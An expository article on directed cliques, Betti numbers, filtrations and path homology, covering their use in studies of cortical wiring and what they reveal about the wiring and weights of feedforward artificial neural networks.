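# What directed topological invariants reveal about learned computation in neural networks

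## What are directed cliques, holes and Betti numbers?

Directed topological invariants are numbers that describe how the one-way connections of a network fit together. Some count groups of neurons in which every pair is connected and all the connections follow a single order. Others count the holes that such groups leave between them. The ideas come from algebraic topology, the branch of mathematics that describes shapes by properties that survive stretching and bending. Neuroscientists have used them to study brain wiring. *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* (Reimann, Nolte and colleagues, 2017), for example, applied them to a digital reconstruction of rat cortex. An artificial neural network also consists of units, called neurons, that pass signals along one-way connections, and training sets the strengths of those connections. Researchers can therefore compute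 the same numbers for an artificial network and test whether they reflect what it has learned.

### Directed cliques and the complex they form

A directed graph is a set V of points and a set E of ordered pairs of distinct points. Here the points are neurons, and the pair (v, w), also written v → w, is a connection from v to w. Under the usual conventions, v → w and w → v may both be present, but no neuron connects to itself (Lütgehetmann, Govc and colleagues, 2019, *Computing persistent homology of directed flag complexes*).

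A directed clique is a group of neurons that can be ordered so that each connects to all later ones. In symbols, it is a sequence

(v₀, v₁, …, vₖ) with vᵢ → vⱼ whenever i < j.

A directed clique with neurons v₀, …, vₖ has dimension k, one less than the number of neurons. A single neuron has dimension 0, a connection has dimension 1, and a feedforward triangle u → v, v → w, u → w has dimension 2. The neuron v₀ is the clique's source, since it connects to all the others, and vₖ is its sink, since all the others connect to it. Many papers call a directed clique a directed simplex.

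Requiring a common order rules out some all-to-all connected groups, and the share it rules out grows with group size. There are eight ways to put one-way connections between all pairs of three neurons, and in two of them the connections run in a circle, so no neuron comes first. For four neurons, Reimann and colleagues count 64 ways, of which 24 are directed cliques (one for each ordering of the neurons) and 40 contain a circular route. If each direction were chosen by a coin flip, about 12% of all-to-all groups of five neurons would be directed cliques, and about 0.015% of groups of eight.

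Removing any neuron from a directed clique leaves a smaller directed clique, called a face of the original. The faces of a four-neuron clique include four triangles and six connections. Clique counts in different dimensions are therefore not independent. For example, a single clique of eight neurons adds 56 to the triangle count.

The directed flag complex is the collection of all directed cliques of a graph. Geometrically, it consists of a point for each neuron, a line segment for each connection, a filled-in triangle for each directed triangle and a solid tetrahedron for each four-neuron clique, glued together along the faces they share. The connections completely determine the complex.

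### Counting holes

A hole is a region that cliques surround but do not fill. To count holes without looking at a picture, mathematicians use a boundary map, which sends each clique to the faces around its edge. Let Cₖ be the vector space with one basis element for every directed clique of dimension k, so that its elements are sums of cliques with numerical coefficients. The boundary map ∂ₖ from Cₖ to Cₖ₋₁ removes one neuron at a time, with alternating signs:

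∂ₖ(v₀, …, vₖ) = Σᵢ (−1)ⁱ (v₀, …, vₖ with vᵢ left out).

For a connection this gives ∂(v, w) = w − v, the end minus the start. For a triangle it gives ∂(u, v, w) = (v, w) − (u, w) + (u, v). This is the route from u through v to w and then back to u, with a minus sign on (u, w) because the route follows that connection backwards.

A cycle is a sum of cliques whose boundary is zero. In dimension 1 that means a closed route, or a combination of closed routes. The word is slightly treacherous, because a cycle in this algebraic sense may run against some of the arrows; a closed route that follows every arrow is a directed cycle. A boundary is a sum of cliques that arises by applying ∂ to something one dimension higher. Every boundary is a cycle, since applying ∂ twice always gives zero. The converse fails exactly where the complex has a hole: there, a cycle goes round a region that no higher cliques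 fill. The k-th Betti number counts the independent cycles and subtracts those that higher cliques fill:

βₖ = dim ker ∂ₖ − rank ∂ₖ₊₁.

Here ker ∂ₖ is the space of cycles, and the rank is the dimension of the space of boundaries. β₀ is the number of separate pieces of the graph, β₁ is the number of unfilled loops, and β₂ is the number of enclosed cavities.

The Euler characteristic compresses all this into one number. If nₖ is the number of directed cliques of dimension k, then

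χ = n₀ − n₁ + n₂ − … = β₀ − β₁ + β₂ − …

The two alternating sums are equal by a standard theorem, which *Topological Analysis of the Connectome of Digital Reconstructions of Neural Microcircuits* (Dłotko, Hess and colleagues, 2016) also uses. χ therefore takes much less computation than the Betti numbers, because counting cliques is enough. However, χ doesn't change if a network gains one loop and one cavity. Both of the brain studies named so far calculate modulo 2, where plus and minus are the same, so the signs above disappear. The Betti numbers in the examples below are the same either way.

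Take four neurons with the connections a → b, a → c, b → d and c → d. Signals leave a, pass through b or c, and arrive at d. No three of these neurons are all connected to one another, so the complex has four points, four segments and no triangles, and χ = 4 − 4 = 0. To find the cycles, give the four connections unknown coefficients and require the total at every neuron to vanish. Up to a multiple, one solution remains:

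z = (a, b) + (b, d) − (c, d) − (a, c).

The loop goes from a to d through b and returns through c. No triangles fill it, so β₁ = 1. The graph is in one piece, so β₀ = 1, and β₀ − β₁ = 0 matches the clique count of 4 neurons minus 4 connections. In fully connected layered networks, where connections run only from one layer to the next, β₁ is always 1 minus the number of neurons plus the number of connections (Chowdhury, Gebhart and colleagues, 2019, *Path homologies of deep feedforward networks*). Here that is 1 − 4 + 4 = 1.

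Now add the direct connection a → d. It creates two directed triangles, (a, b, d) and (a, c, d), whose boundaries are

∂(a, b, d) = (b, d) − (a, d) + (a, b)
∂(a, c, d) = (c, d) − (a, d) + (a, c).

Subtracting one triangle's boundary from the other's cancels the new connection and leaves exactly z, so the old loop is now a boundary and the hole has closed. Five connections in a connected graph of four neurons give 5 − 3 = 2 independent cycles. The two triangles fill both, so β₁ = 0. The Euler characteristic is 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. The extra connection has therefore removed a loop, although by a naive count it would add one.

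Cavities of dimension 2 need slightly more neurons. One example has six neurons in three layers of two, with each neuron connected to every neuron in every later layer. This gives 12 connections and eight directed triangles, each with one neuron from each layer. The triangles form the surface of a hollow octahedron, so β₀ = 1, β₁ = 0, β₂ = 1 and χ = 6 − 12 + 8 = 2. Holes in these complexes depend on missing connections as much as on present ones. Reimann and colleagues illustrate a cavity with eight triangles, and point out that adding a connection between any two unconnected neurons would fill it with solid tetrahedra.

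### Where direction matters

Much of this would work even if the edges had no direction. Topologists have studied the older, undirected construction, called the clique complex, for decades. It fills in every group of points that are all joined to one another. The directed version differs from it in two situations.

In the directed 3-cycle a → b → c → a, all three pairs are connected, so the undirected complex fills the triangle and has no hole. But no ordering of the three neurons makes every connection point forward, so they do not form a directed clique. The loop stays unfilled in the directed complex, and β₁ = 1. *Towards a Quantitative Theory of Digraph-Based Complexes* (Baldo, 2024) compares this cycle with the directed triangle, which has one connection reversed and no hole. Reversing one connection also changes the four-neuron example. Adding d → a to the original four connections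 gives the same undirected graph as adding a → d, but both triangles become 3-cycles and neither is filled, so β₁ rises from 1 to 2 and χ falls to −1.

A larger graph can contain both kinds of triangle. *Persistent Directed Flag Laplacian* (Jones and Wei, 2023) gives an example with five points and seven connections: a → d, b → a, b → c, c → e, d → b, d → c and e → d. In three of its triples, every pair of points is connected. One of these, ordered d, b, c, is a directed clique and the other two are 3-cycles, so the Betti numbers are β₀ = 1, β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 0. An undirected complex would fill all three triangles and have no loops.

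The other situation is a reciprocal pair, a → b together with b → a. An undirected graph has only one edge between a and b, but the directed flag complex has two segments with the same endpoints. Since ∂[(a, b) + (b, a)] = (b − a) + (a − b) = 0, the pair forms a loop and β₁ = 1. A third neuron c can fill this loop if a and b both connect to it. Then (a, b, c) and (b, a, c) are two different directed triangles on the same three neurons, and their boundaries add up to the reciprocal loop. A network full of two-way connections may therefore have far fewer unfilled loops than reciprocal pairs.

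Yasutake and Inoue (2026), in *Preserving Orientation and Transition Order in Transition Network Analysis*, found both situations in real data. Their graph has nine points, each a kind of behaviour in students' group work, and the weight of a connection is the probability that one behaviour follows another. Reaching consensus leads to planning with probability 0.396, and planning leads back to consensus with probability 0.290. When they kept only connections above a cut-off anywhere between 0.239 and 0.290, the directed complex had exactly one loop, formed by this reciprocal pair, and the undirected complex had none. At cut-offs between about 0.147 and 0.172, a 3-cycle of consensus, co-regulation and emotion also left a hole in the directed complex that was filled in the undirected one. They then listed all 437 directed graphs in which every point has the same number of incoming and outgoing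 connections as in the data at a cut-off of 0.26. In 142 of these, about a third, the directed complex also had one loop and the undirected complex had none, so this difference is not evidence of unusual organisation.

Both situations need a route that returns to its start. Signals in a feedforward network only move towards the output, so its graph has no such route and is acyclic. In any acyclic graph, every all-to-all group has exactly one consistent order and is therefore a directed clique. The directed and undirected complexes then have the same Betti numbers.

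### Weighted connections: filtrations and Betti curves

The connections of a trained network usually vary in strength, so a graph drawn from them depends on how strong a connection must be to count. A filtration uses a range of thresholds instead of a single one. For each threshold t, the connections with strength at least t define a directed flag complex. As t falls, connections enter from strongest to weakest and the complex can only grow. A clique enters together with its weakest connection, so it never appears before its faces.

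Suppose all four neurons in the four-neuron example are present from the start, and their connections have strengths 0.9 (a → b), 0.8 (b → d), 0.7 (a → c), 0.6 (c → d) and 0.3 (a → d).

| Threshold | Connection that enters | Connections | Triangles | β₀ | β₁ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | a → b | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.8 | b → d | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
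| 0.7 | a → c | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | c → d | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | a → d | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three connections join the separate neurons into one piece. The fourth completes the loop, and the fifth fills it. Persistent homology records the thresholds at which each hole appears and disappears. In this example, the record for dimension 1 has a single entry, a loop that appears at 0.6 and disappears at 0.3. A persistence diagram plots each entry as a point. If a hole persists over a wide range of thresholds, its point lies far from the diagonal.

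A Betti curve plots a Betti number against the threshold and keeps less information than persistent homology. The curve for β₁ here is 0 above 0.6, then 1 until the threshold reaches 0.3, then 0 again. Two filtrations can have the same Betti curve but different persistent homology, because a curve that stays at 1 might come from one lasting loop or from several short-lived ones in succession. Jones and Wei give an example in dimension 0 in which a growing graph has two separate pieces at every stage, but only one piece carries over from each stage to the next. Persistent homology detects the difference by tracking holes from an earlier complex X into a later complex Y that contains it. Every cycle in X is also a cycle in Y, and the persistent Betti number is the number of independent holes of X that are still unfilled in Y.

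Betti curves and persistence diagrams can also be used to measure how different two networks are. Baldo defines the distance between two Betti curves from the area between them, and describes distances between persistence diagrams that match up their points as closely as possible. These matching distances are stable, meaning that a small change in the connection strengths moves the diagram only slightly. A Betti number at one fixed threshold is not stable in this way, as an example from Yasutake and Inoue shows. Their data give the same graph at cut-offs of 0.24 and 0.26. But when they resampled the students' behaviour sequences 1,000 times, they again found one directed loop and no undirected loop in 99.0% of the samples at 0.26 and only 52.7% at 0.24. One connection has a weight of 0.2391, just below the lower cut-off, and it rose above that cut-off in many resamples.

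### What "invariant" means, and what would count as success

Two directed graphs are isomorphic if the points of one can be relabelled to give the other, with the same connections in the same directions. A quantity is an invariant if it is the same for any two isomorphic graphs. Clique counts, Betti numbers and the Euler characteristic are all invariants. If the relabelling also preserves connection strengths, the two graphs have the same persistent homology and Betti curves.

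This property is useful for artificial networks because the numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two hidden neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, does not change the function the network computes. There is therefore no reason for the seventeenth neuron in one network to correspond to the seventeenth in another that was trained separately. Invariants allow the two networks to be compared without matching their neurons.

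These invariants are guaranteed to stay the same only when neurons are relabelled. In a network of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and block negative ones, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, but it can push connections across a threshold and change every Betti number. Different graphs can also have the same invariants. A single neuron, a directed triangle and a chain of ten neurons all have β₀ = 1, no holes and χ = 1. The connections a → b, a → d, c → b and c → d form one unfilled loop, as in the original four-neuron example, although here a and c only send connections and b and d only receive them. Path homology, which builds holes from directed paths instead of cliques, distinguishes these two graphs. *First Betti number of the path homology of random directed graphs* (Chaplin, 2021) lists this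 extra resolution among the method's advantages, though path homology requires more computation.

Ignoring which neuron is which also discards information that may matter. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) hand-built a small network that sorts points in the plane into four quadrants, and for each quadrant recorded which groups of neurons influence which others. The four resulting complexes each have ten connections and four triangles. They share no connections, but they are identical after relabelling, so every invariant has the same value for all four. A distance that keeps the neurons' labels separates them easily. The invariants therefore can't show which quadrant the network is handling, but they arguably give the right answer about what kind of procedure it follows, since it applies the same procedure in all four quadrants.

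The test needs a definite contrast, such as two tasks, or two algorithms for the same task. Each side needs several networks trained from different random starting weights, and the invariants must differ more between the two sides than among networks on the same side. Otherwise the difference could be an accident of training. The difference must also exceed what cruder properties produce, such as the number of neurons, the density of connections or the spread of their strengths, so the comparison needs a null model, a family of random networks that share those properties. It should also include untrained networks, because a high clique count in a trained network is not by itself a sign of learning. When Bleher repeated the quadrant analysis on networks with random weights, the complexes were about as large as those of trained networks, and for one design five of the twelve untrained complexes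 were larger than the trained complex for the same quadrant. The invariants distinguish two learned computations if, with the threshold and method fixed beforehand, they can be used to classify new networks that were not used to choose them, and do so more accurately than the cruder properties can.

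## What did directed clique counts show in brain wiring?

Much of the interest in directed cliques comes from a computer model of a small block of rat cortex that processes touch. The Blue Brain Project at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne built the model from measurements of cell types, cell densities and the shapes of individual neurons. It represents a two-week-old rat and has about 31,000 neurons and 8 million connections. An algorithm chose these connections from the places where the branches of two model neurons come close together, following rules based on experiments, rather than anyone tracing them in tissue. Dłotko and colleagues and Reimann and colleagues analysed 42 versions of the model, seven for each of five rats and seven for an average of the five. Later studies looked for the same patterns in wiring traced from electron microscope images of real tissue.

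### Cliques and holes in the model

The largest directed cliques in the model have eight neurons. Dłotko and colleagues give approximate counts for the smaller sizes, which the table below compares with chance. In a uniform random graph, every possible connection is present with the same probability p, which is 0.8% here. A directed clique of m neurons needs m(m − 1)/2 connections. Counting every possible order, the expected number among n neurons is

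n(n − 1)…(n − m + 1) × p^(m(m − 1)/2).

| Neurons in the clique | Dimension | Cortex model (approximate) | Expected in a uniform random graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 100 million | 15 million |
| 4 | 3 | 100 million | 240,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 million | 31 |
| 6 | 5 | 100,000 | 0.00003 |
| 7 | 6 | 1,000 | practically 0 |

The model has roughly seven times as many three-neuron cliques as chance would produce, several hundred times as many four-neuron cliques, and several hundred thousand times as many five-neuron cliques.

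A uniform random graph is a weak control, because cortical neurons connect mostly to nearby neurons and some cell types connect more than others. Reimann and colleagues added two stricter controls with the same number of connections as the model. The first follows Peters' rule, the idea that neurons connect at random wherever their branches meet. They listed every pair in which the axon (output branch) of one neuron passes within a micrometre of a dendrite (input branch) of the other, then deleted pairs at random until 8 million remained. For the second, they sorted the neurons into 55 types by shape and replaced each connection's target with a random neuron of the same type at a similar distance. Both controls had far fewer cliques of three or more neurons than the model, and the relative difference grew with clique size.

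The model also had holes of higher dimension than the other networks. Every version of the model had holes of dimension 5, while the uniform and Peters' rule networks had none above dimension 3, and the networks matched for cell type and distance had none above dimension 4. The counts in these highest dimensions are small, however. Dłotko and colleagues found between 1 and 80 holes of dimension 5 (β₅) across versions of the model, and at most 6 holes of dimension 4 (β₄) in their own networks matched for type and distance.

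The complex was too large for them to compute the Betti numbers between β₀ and β₅, but the Euler characteristic, which is on the order of 10⁷ in every version, gives a partial answer. β₀ can't exceed 31,000, and the only other terms that raise the total are β₂ and β₄, so those two must add up to roughly 10⁷ or more. The expected clique counts above give a uniform random graph an Euler characteristic of about 7 million. Having millions of holes is therefore not in itself a sign of organisation, since a random graph has them too.

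Reimann and colleagues also found that β₅ and the Euler characteristic together revealed differences between versions built from different rats. This is a modest case of classifying networks by their invariants. But the seven versions for each rat share the same layer heights and cell densities, so cruder quantities such as the number of neurons might also separate one rat's versions from another's.

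Neither of the stricter controls preserves both the number of incoming and outgoing connections of every neuron. This matters because a neuron with many connections can belong to thousands of cliques. In *Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity undergirds efficient, robust, and reliable neural codes*, Egas Santander, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared the cortex model with random networks that preserve both numbers, and still found significantly more cliques than chance. They found the same in three wiring diagrams traced from real animals: the worm *C. elegans*, a fruit fly larva and a piece of mouse cortex.

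A much larger successor to the model shows how strongly clique counts depend on the rules that place the connections. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, describe a model with 4.2 million neurons, over a hundred times as many as before. Its local connections come from the same algorithm, and their largest cliques still have dimension 7. A second algorithm adds connections that reach into neighbouring regions. These form cliques of dimension up to 15 alone and up to 18 when combined with the local connections. Seven neurons are the sources of all 15,108 of the largest cliques among the longer connections, so a count in the thousands can come from one small, heavily connected group counted many times.

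### Evidence from tissue

In the 2017 study, Reimann and colleagues first made a small check of the model against tissue. They recorded from up to 12 neurons at a time in slices of rat cortex, stimulating one neuron to see which of the others responded. In 55 experiments they found a substantial number of directed cliques with up to four neurons, and one with five. They then simulated the procedure 100,000 times in the model. Clique sizes had a similar distribution in the model, but cliques were less frequent than in the tissue, so they may be more common in real cortex than in the model.

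Finding larger cliques requires a complete wiring diagram. The MICrONS dataset provides one for about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, reconstructed by software from electron microscope images. *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* (Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues, 2024) analysed 15 overlapping blocks of it. The central block has 14,559 excitatory neurons, which make the neurons they connect to more likely to fire, and 819,869 connections between them. It contains directed cliques of dimension up to 7, the same maximum as in the rat model. Uniform random graphs had none above dimension 3, and random networks in which the chance of a connection depends on distance had significantly fewer cliques than the tissue.

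The reconstruction software makes mistakes, but these are unlikely to have created the cliques. The software finds about 89% of synapses, the contact points between neurons, and about 96% of those it reports are real. Reimann and colleagues calculated that a structureless network dense enough to contain a clique of eight neurons would match the density they observed only if the software had missed at least 94% of the connections. They also found that neurons whose reconstruction people had checked by hand belonged to more cliques than unchecked neurons, even after allowing for the checked neurons' larger number of connections.

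The tissue data also showed differences between positions in a clique. In cliques of dimension 6, about four times as many different neurons occupy the sink position as the source position, so signals can spread from a small group of neurons to a larger one. Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, receive connections mainly from neurons near the source of a clique and send connections mainly to neurons near its sink. Both patterns nearly vanish if one compares only the two ends of single connections, and the distance-based networks lack them. Undirected cliques could not show either pattern because they have no source or sink.

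Reimann and colleagues infer that a common set of source neurons excites several groups of target neurons, which then compete through inhibition. The wiring contains the routes for such competition, but they did not observe it. Other researchers had recorded the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched visual stimuli. In those recordings, connected neurons had more strongly correlated activity if their connection belonged to a clique of dimension above 4, or if they were the last two neurons in a clique. This agrees with the earlier simulations of the rat model, in which the last two neurons also had the highest correlations, probably because they share the most inputs.

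### Active cliques during a stimulus

The best-known results about holes and brain activity come entirely from simulation. Both groups that studied the rat model sent it signals through virtual fibres from the thalamus, which relays sensory information to the cortex. They divided time into 5-millisecond steps. For each step, they built an activity graph by keeping only the connections in the wiring graph whose sending neuron fired during the step and whose receiving neuron fired within the next few milliseconds.

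Reimann and colleagues used nine stimuli in their 2017 study. About 50 milliseconds after a stimulus began, many loops appeared in the activity graph, followed by holes of dimension 2 and then 3. The number of loops began to fall while the number of holes of dimension 3 (β₃) was still rising, and after β₃ peaked the holes disappeared quickly. The sequence lasted about 100 milliseconds. More synchronous input produced more holes, but the order of events was the same for different stimuli and for models built from different rats. They conjectured that active cliques represent features of a stimulus and that holes represent associations between features. None of their simulations linked a particular clique or hole to a feature, and because the sequence was common to all the stimuli, the stimulus can't be identified from the sequence alone.

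The activity graphs also contained far more large cliques than the number of active connections would suggest. The comparison graphs had the same number of connections, but these were chosen independently at random, which makes a large excess almost inevitable. Suppose that each neuron fires independently with probability one half, and that a connection is active whenever both of its neurons fire. A quarter of the connections are then active on average, and a clique of six neurons is fully active with probability 1/64. If a quarter of the connections were instead chosen independently, the probability of including all 15 of that clique's connections would be about one in a billion. Connections in a clique tend to be active together simply because they share neurons, so the excess is weak evidence that the network uses cliques in any special way.

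Dłotko and colleagues tested more directly whether invariants can identify an input. They stimulated the model through fibres arranged either in a point or in a circle, adjusting the number of fibres so that the average firing rate was nearly the same for both. At each time step, they trained a simple classifier on a single quantity, using 15 of the 20 trials of each stimulus, and tested it on the other five, repeating this for 500 random splits. In the first 5 milliseconds, classifiers using the number of active connections, the number of triangles, β₁ or β₂ all distinguished the stimuli very well, and far better than those using firing rates. Between 10 and 50 milliseconds, no quantity worked very well. Just after the second stimulation, at 55 to 60 milliseconds, only the triangle count and β₂ did.

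The later time step is more interesting because the number of active connections was not enough there. But β₂ had no clear advantage over the triangle count, which takes less computation. The firing rate was also a weak baseline, because the experimenters had chosen the stimuli to make it uninformative. They did not test undirected versions of the same quantities, so the results don't establish whether direction helped.

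### Reliable and efficient coding

Neurons respond somewhat differently each time an animal receives the same stimulus. If many neurons carry the same signal, the group can tolerate this noise, but it can represent fewer different things. Egas Santander and colleagues used the MICrONS tissue data and simulations of the rat model to ask whether cliques help explain how cortex handles this trade-off.

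In both the simulation and the mouse recordings, neurons in larger cliques tended to follow the activity of the whole population more closely. A neuron's neighbourhood is that neuron together with all the neurons connected to it. The neighbourhood's complexity was measured by how far its clique counts depart from those of a random network of the same size. A neighbourhood counted as efficient if its neurons' activity was mostly uncorrelated, so that many independent patterns were needed to describe it. In the simulation, more complex neighbourhoods were less efficient. This could not be tested in the mouse because each recording covered at most 2.5% of the neurons, too few to measure a neighbourhood's efficiency.

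The simulations also included a decoding task with eight stimuli, each presented 100 times in random order. A classifier had to identify the stimulus from the activity of 50 neighbourhoods. Restricting the choice to the least complex 1% of neighbourhoods gave similar or better accuracy with fewer neurons. Clique counts thus helped to locate the most useful neurons for reading out the stimulus, which were in the neighbourhoods that looked most like random networks rather than in those rich in cliques.

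Complex neighbourhoods might still help by making the whole network more reliable, meaning that neurons respond more consistently when a stimulus is repeated. Egas Santander and colleagues tested this by rewiring the model and running it again, which supports causal conclusions that the tissue data cannot. Simplifying the wiring made the network less reliable on average. Making it more complex improved reliability, but even an extreme increase in the number of cliques raised the average by less than 1%. Adding reciprocal connections had a stronger effect for a similar number of changed connections, though an eightfold increase in reciprocal connections pushed the network into synchronous firing. Egas Santander and colleagues conclude that large cliques are a convenient marker of some other structural property that improves reliability, and do not improve it on their own.

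Evidence about individual neurons is also mixed. In the simulations and in the mouse recordings, neurons in larger cliques responded more reliably. Across the whole network, however, the complexity of a neuron's neighbourhood had almost no correlation with its reliability. Reliability differed only between the 100 most complex and the 100 least complex neighbourhoods, and the paper's main text and figure caption contradict each other about which group was more reliable.

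### Connections that change with experience

The closest biological case to training an artificial network is a simulation by Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*. They simulated 211,712 neurons from the newer rat model and let the synapses between excitatory neurons strengthen or weaken under a calcium-based rule. For ten minutes of simulated time, the network received one of ten input patterns every half second, in random order. Only about 7% of synapses changed, mostly in the first minute or two.

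Ecker and colleagues then counted the directed cliques formed by all the connections that had changed. For comparison, they chose the same number of connections at random between the same sending and receiving neurons. The changed connections formed many more cliques, and their largest clique had two more neurons than the largest in the random sample. Firing rates may explain part of this difference, because connections between very active neurons changed more often and the random sample was not matched for activity.

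They also tested whether the wiring around a connection predicts whether and how it will change. For a connection u → v, they counted the single neurons that send signals to both u and v or, in higher versions of the measure, the cliques formed by such neurons. The higher this count, the more likely the connection was to change. Among the connections that did change, those with the highest counts tended to strengthen and those with the lowest tended to weaken. The MICrONS data support part of this prediction. Connections with higher counts had a larger total synapse volume, a sign of a stronger connection. But the data show the tissue at only one moment, so they can't show that those connections grew stronger through experience.

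After the simulated plasticity, groups of neurons that fire together responded more consistently to most of the input patterns, and one group that had responded to two patterns split into two groups, each responding to only one. Individual neurons became slightly less reliable. The network had no task, so these results show changes in how it represented its inputs, but not whether those changes improved performance.

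The plasticity rule changed only the strengths of existing connections, so the wiring had the same clique counts and Betti numbers before and after learning. To detect this kind of learning, an analysis would have to include connection strengths, for example through a filtration, or compare activity graphs.

Real brains also form and remove connections. In their electron-microscopy study, Reimann and colleagues tried a rewiring rule based on the plasticity results. It removed connections that belonged only to small cliques and favoured new connections between neurons already in large ones. Changing just 1.2% of the connections in the rat model raised its clique counts significantly, which is unsurprising because the rule was designed to create large cliques. The change also made signals spread from few sources to many targets, as in the mouse tissue, but it made the inhibition between cliques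 less specific, and so less like that in the tissue.

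## What do the invariants say about wiring and weights alone?

The wiring of a brain differs from one animal to another, so counting its cliques measures something about that particular brain, whereas the wiring of an artificial network is usually a design decision. In a fully connected feedforward network, the designer chooses the number of layers and the number of neurons in each (the layer's width), and every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) describes the standard way to turn such a network into a directed graph, with one point for each neuron and one arrow for each connection. Training changes the connections' strengths but does not add or remove any connections.

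### The wiring of a fully connected network

The formula for β₁ in the first section comes from Chowdhury and colleagues, who also proved that the directed flag complex of this network has no holes of higher dimension. The proof is short. A directed triangle needs a connection that jumps over a layer, and this network has none. Larger cliques contain triangles, so they cannot occur either. The complex is just the graph, which is in one piece, so its Euler characteristic gives

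neurons − connections = β₀ − β₁ = 1 − β₁.

A network with layers of widths 3, 4 and 2 has 9 neurons and 3 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 20 connections, so β₁ = 1 − 9 + 20 = 12. Training does not change this value, whatever the task.

This number does not even identify the architecture. A network with four inputs, five outputs and no hidden layer also has 9 neurons and 20 connections, so again β₁ = 12. Both networks connect every neuron in a group of four to every neuron in a group of five. In the three-layer network, the four are the hidden neurons and the five are the three inputs and two outputs. Reversing the 12 connections that leave the inputs turns this network into the two-layer one without changing the Betti numbers of the directed flag complex.

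### Path homology

*Homologies of path complexes and digraphs* (Grigor'yan, Muranov and colleagues, 2012) develops path homology, which does distinguish these two networks. It starts from allowed paths, which are sequences (v₀, v₁, …, vₚ) in which each neuron connects to the next. A directed clique would also need each neuron to connect to all the later ones.

The boundary map has the same formula as before. However, removing a neuron from the middle of a path may leave two neighbours with no connection between them. Path homology therefore uses only those sums of allowed paths in which all such terms cancel. If Ωₚ is the space of these sums for paths with p connections, the path Betti number in dimension p is

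dim ker(∂ on Ωₚ) − rank(∂ on Ωₚ₊₁).

Every directed clique belongs to Ω because all its faces are directed cliques too. Ω also contains other pieces that can fill holes.

The four-neuron diamond from the first section, with connections a → b, a → c, b → d and c → d, shows the difference. Caputi and Riihimäki (2022), in *Hochschild homology, and a persistent approach via connectivity digraphs*, work through it in both theories. The path (a, b, d) does not belong to Ω₂, since its boundary contains (a, d) and there is no such connection. The path (a, c, d) fails for the same reason. In their difference, the two unwanted terms cancel:

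∂[(a, b, d) − (a, c, d)] = (a, b) + (b, d) − (c, d) − (a, c).

The right-hand side is the loop around the diamond. The two parallel routes from a to d fill it, so the path Betti number in dimension 1 is 0, while the directed flag complex has β₁ = 1. Adding the direct connection a → d closes the hole in the directed flag complex but changes none of the path Betti numbers. If the connections are instead a → b, a → d, c → b and c → d, no path has more than one connection, so nothing can fill the loop and path homology counts one hole. In path homology, a loop made of two routes from one neuron to another is therefore filled, while a loop with two senders and two receivers stays open unless something further along the network fills it.

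*Eigenvalues of the Hodge Laplacian on digraphs* (2024) describes three kinds of two-dimensional piece in this theory: the triangle, the square (a pair of parallel routes, as in the diamond) and the double arrow (a reciprocal pair). Of these, a fully connected feedforward network contains only squares.

For such a network with m layers of widths n₁, …, nₘ, Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the path Betti number in dimension m − 1 is

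(n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1)…(nₘ − 1).

A network with layer widths 3, 4 and 2 has 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 holes, all in dimension 2. A network with layer widths 4 and 5 has 3 × 4 = 12 holes, all in dimension 1. Path homology therefore distinguishes these two architectures, which the directed flag complex could not do.

Counting confirms the 6. There are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 paths from an input to an output. For each of the six input–output pairs, the coefficients of the four paths must add up to zero. This leaves three free choices per pair, so Ω₂ has dimension 18. Filling the 12 loops of the graph uses 12 of these dimensions, and the other 6 are closed surfaces with nothing inside. A typical surface uses two neurons from each layer and the eight paths through them. It is the hollow octahedron from the first section without the connections that skipped the middle layer.

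The general proof fills a cycle by adding a neuron to each of its paths. If the paths of a cycle γ all end in the same layer, before the last one, any neuron z in the next layer can be appended to every path. The longer paths are allowed because the network is fully connected. The remaining terms in the boundary of the extended sum are ∂γ with z appended, and ∂γ = 0, so the boundary is γ, up to sign, and γ is filled. If the paths end in the last layer but begin after the first, putting a neuron from the preceding layer in front of each path fills the cycle in the same way. A cycle whose paths end in several layers splits into separate cycles, one for each layer. The argument fails only for cycles whose paths run from the first layer to the last.

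Full-length cycles can't be filled, because no paths are longer, so we only need to count them. *Recursive Computation of Path Homology for Stratified Digraphs* (Zhu and Chi, 2024) gives a short way to do this. Group the paths in a full-length cycle by their final neuron x, and let γₓ be the part that precedes x. The boundary vanishes only if each γₓ is a cycle in the network without its last layer and all the γₓ add up to zero. If the last layer has n neurons, we can choose n − 1 of these cycles freely, and they determine the remaining one. Each new layer therefore multiplies the count by its width minus one. For a single layer of n₁ neurons, the count is n₁ − 1, the number of independent sums of neurons whose coefficients total zero. For layers of widths 3, 4 and 2, the count is 2 after the first layer, 6 after the second and 6 after the third.

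A layer with only one neuron makes the product zero, so a yes/no classifier with a single output neuron has no path holes. Zhu and Chi point out that a small change to the network can therefore change the count by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, layer widths of 10, 10, 2 and 1 give a count of 0, but adding a second output neuron, with only two new connections, raises it to 9 × 9 × 1 × 1 = 81.

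Path homology is more informative than the directed flag complex here, but it still measures only the layer widths. A trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture therefore have the same path Betti numbers, so an analysis has to use the weights to detect learning.

### Keeping only the strong connections

The obvious next step is a filtration by absolute weight. But removing connections from a layered network cannot create a triangle, so at every threshold

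β₁ = connections − neurons + β₀.

The Betti curve for β₁ contains no information beyond the number of connections above each threshold and the number of separate pieces they form. If two networks have the same architecture and each threshold keeps the same share of their connections, their β₁ curves can differ only where their β₀ curves do.

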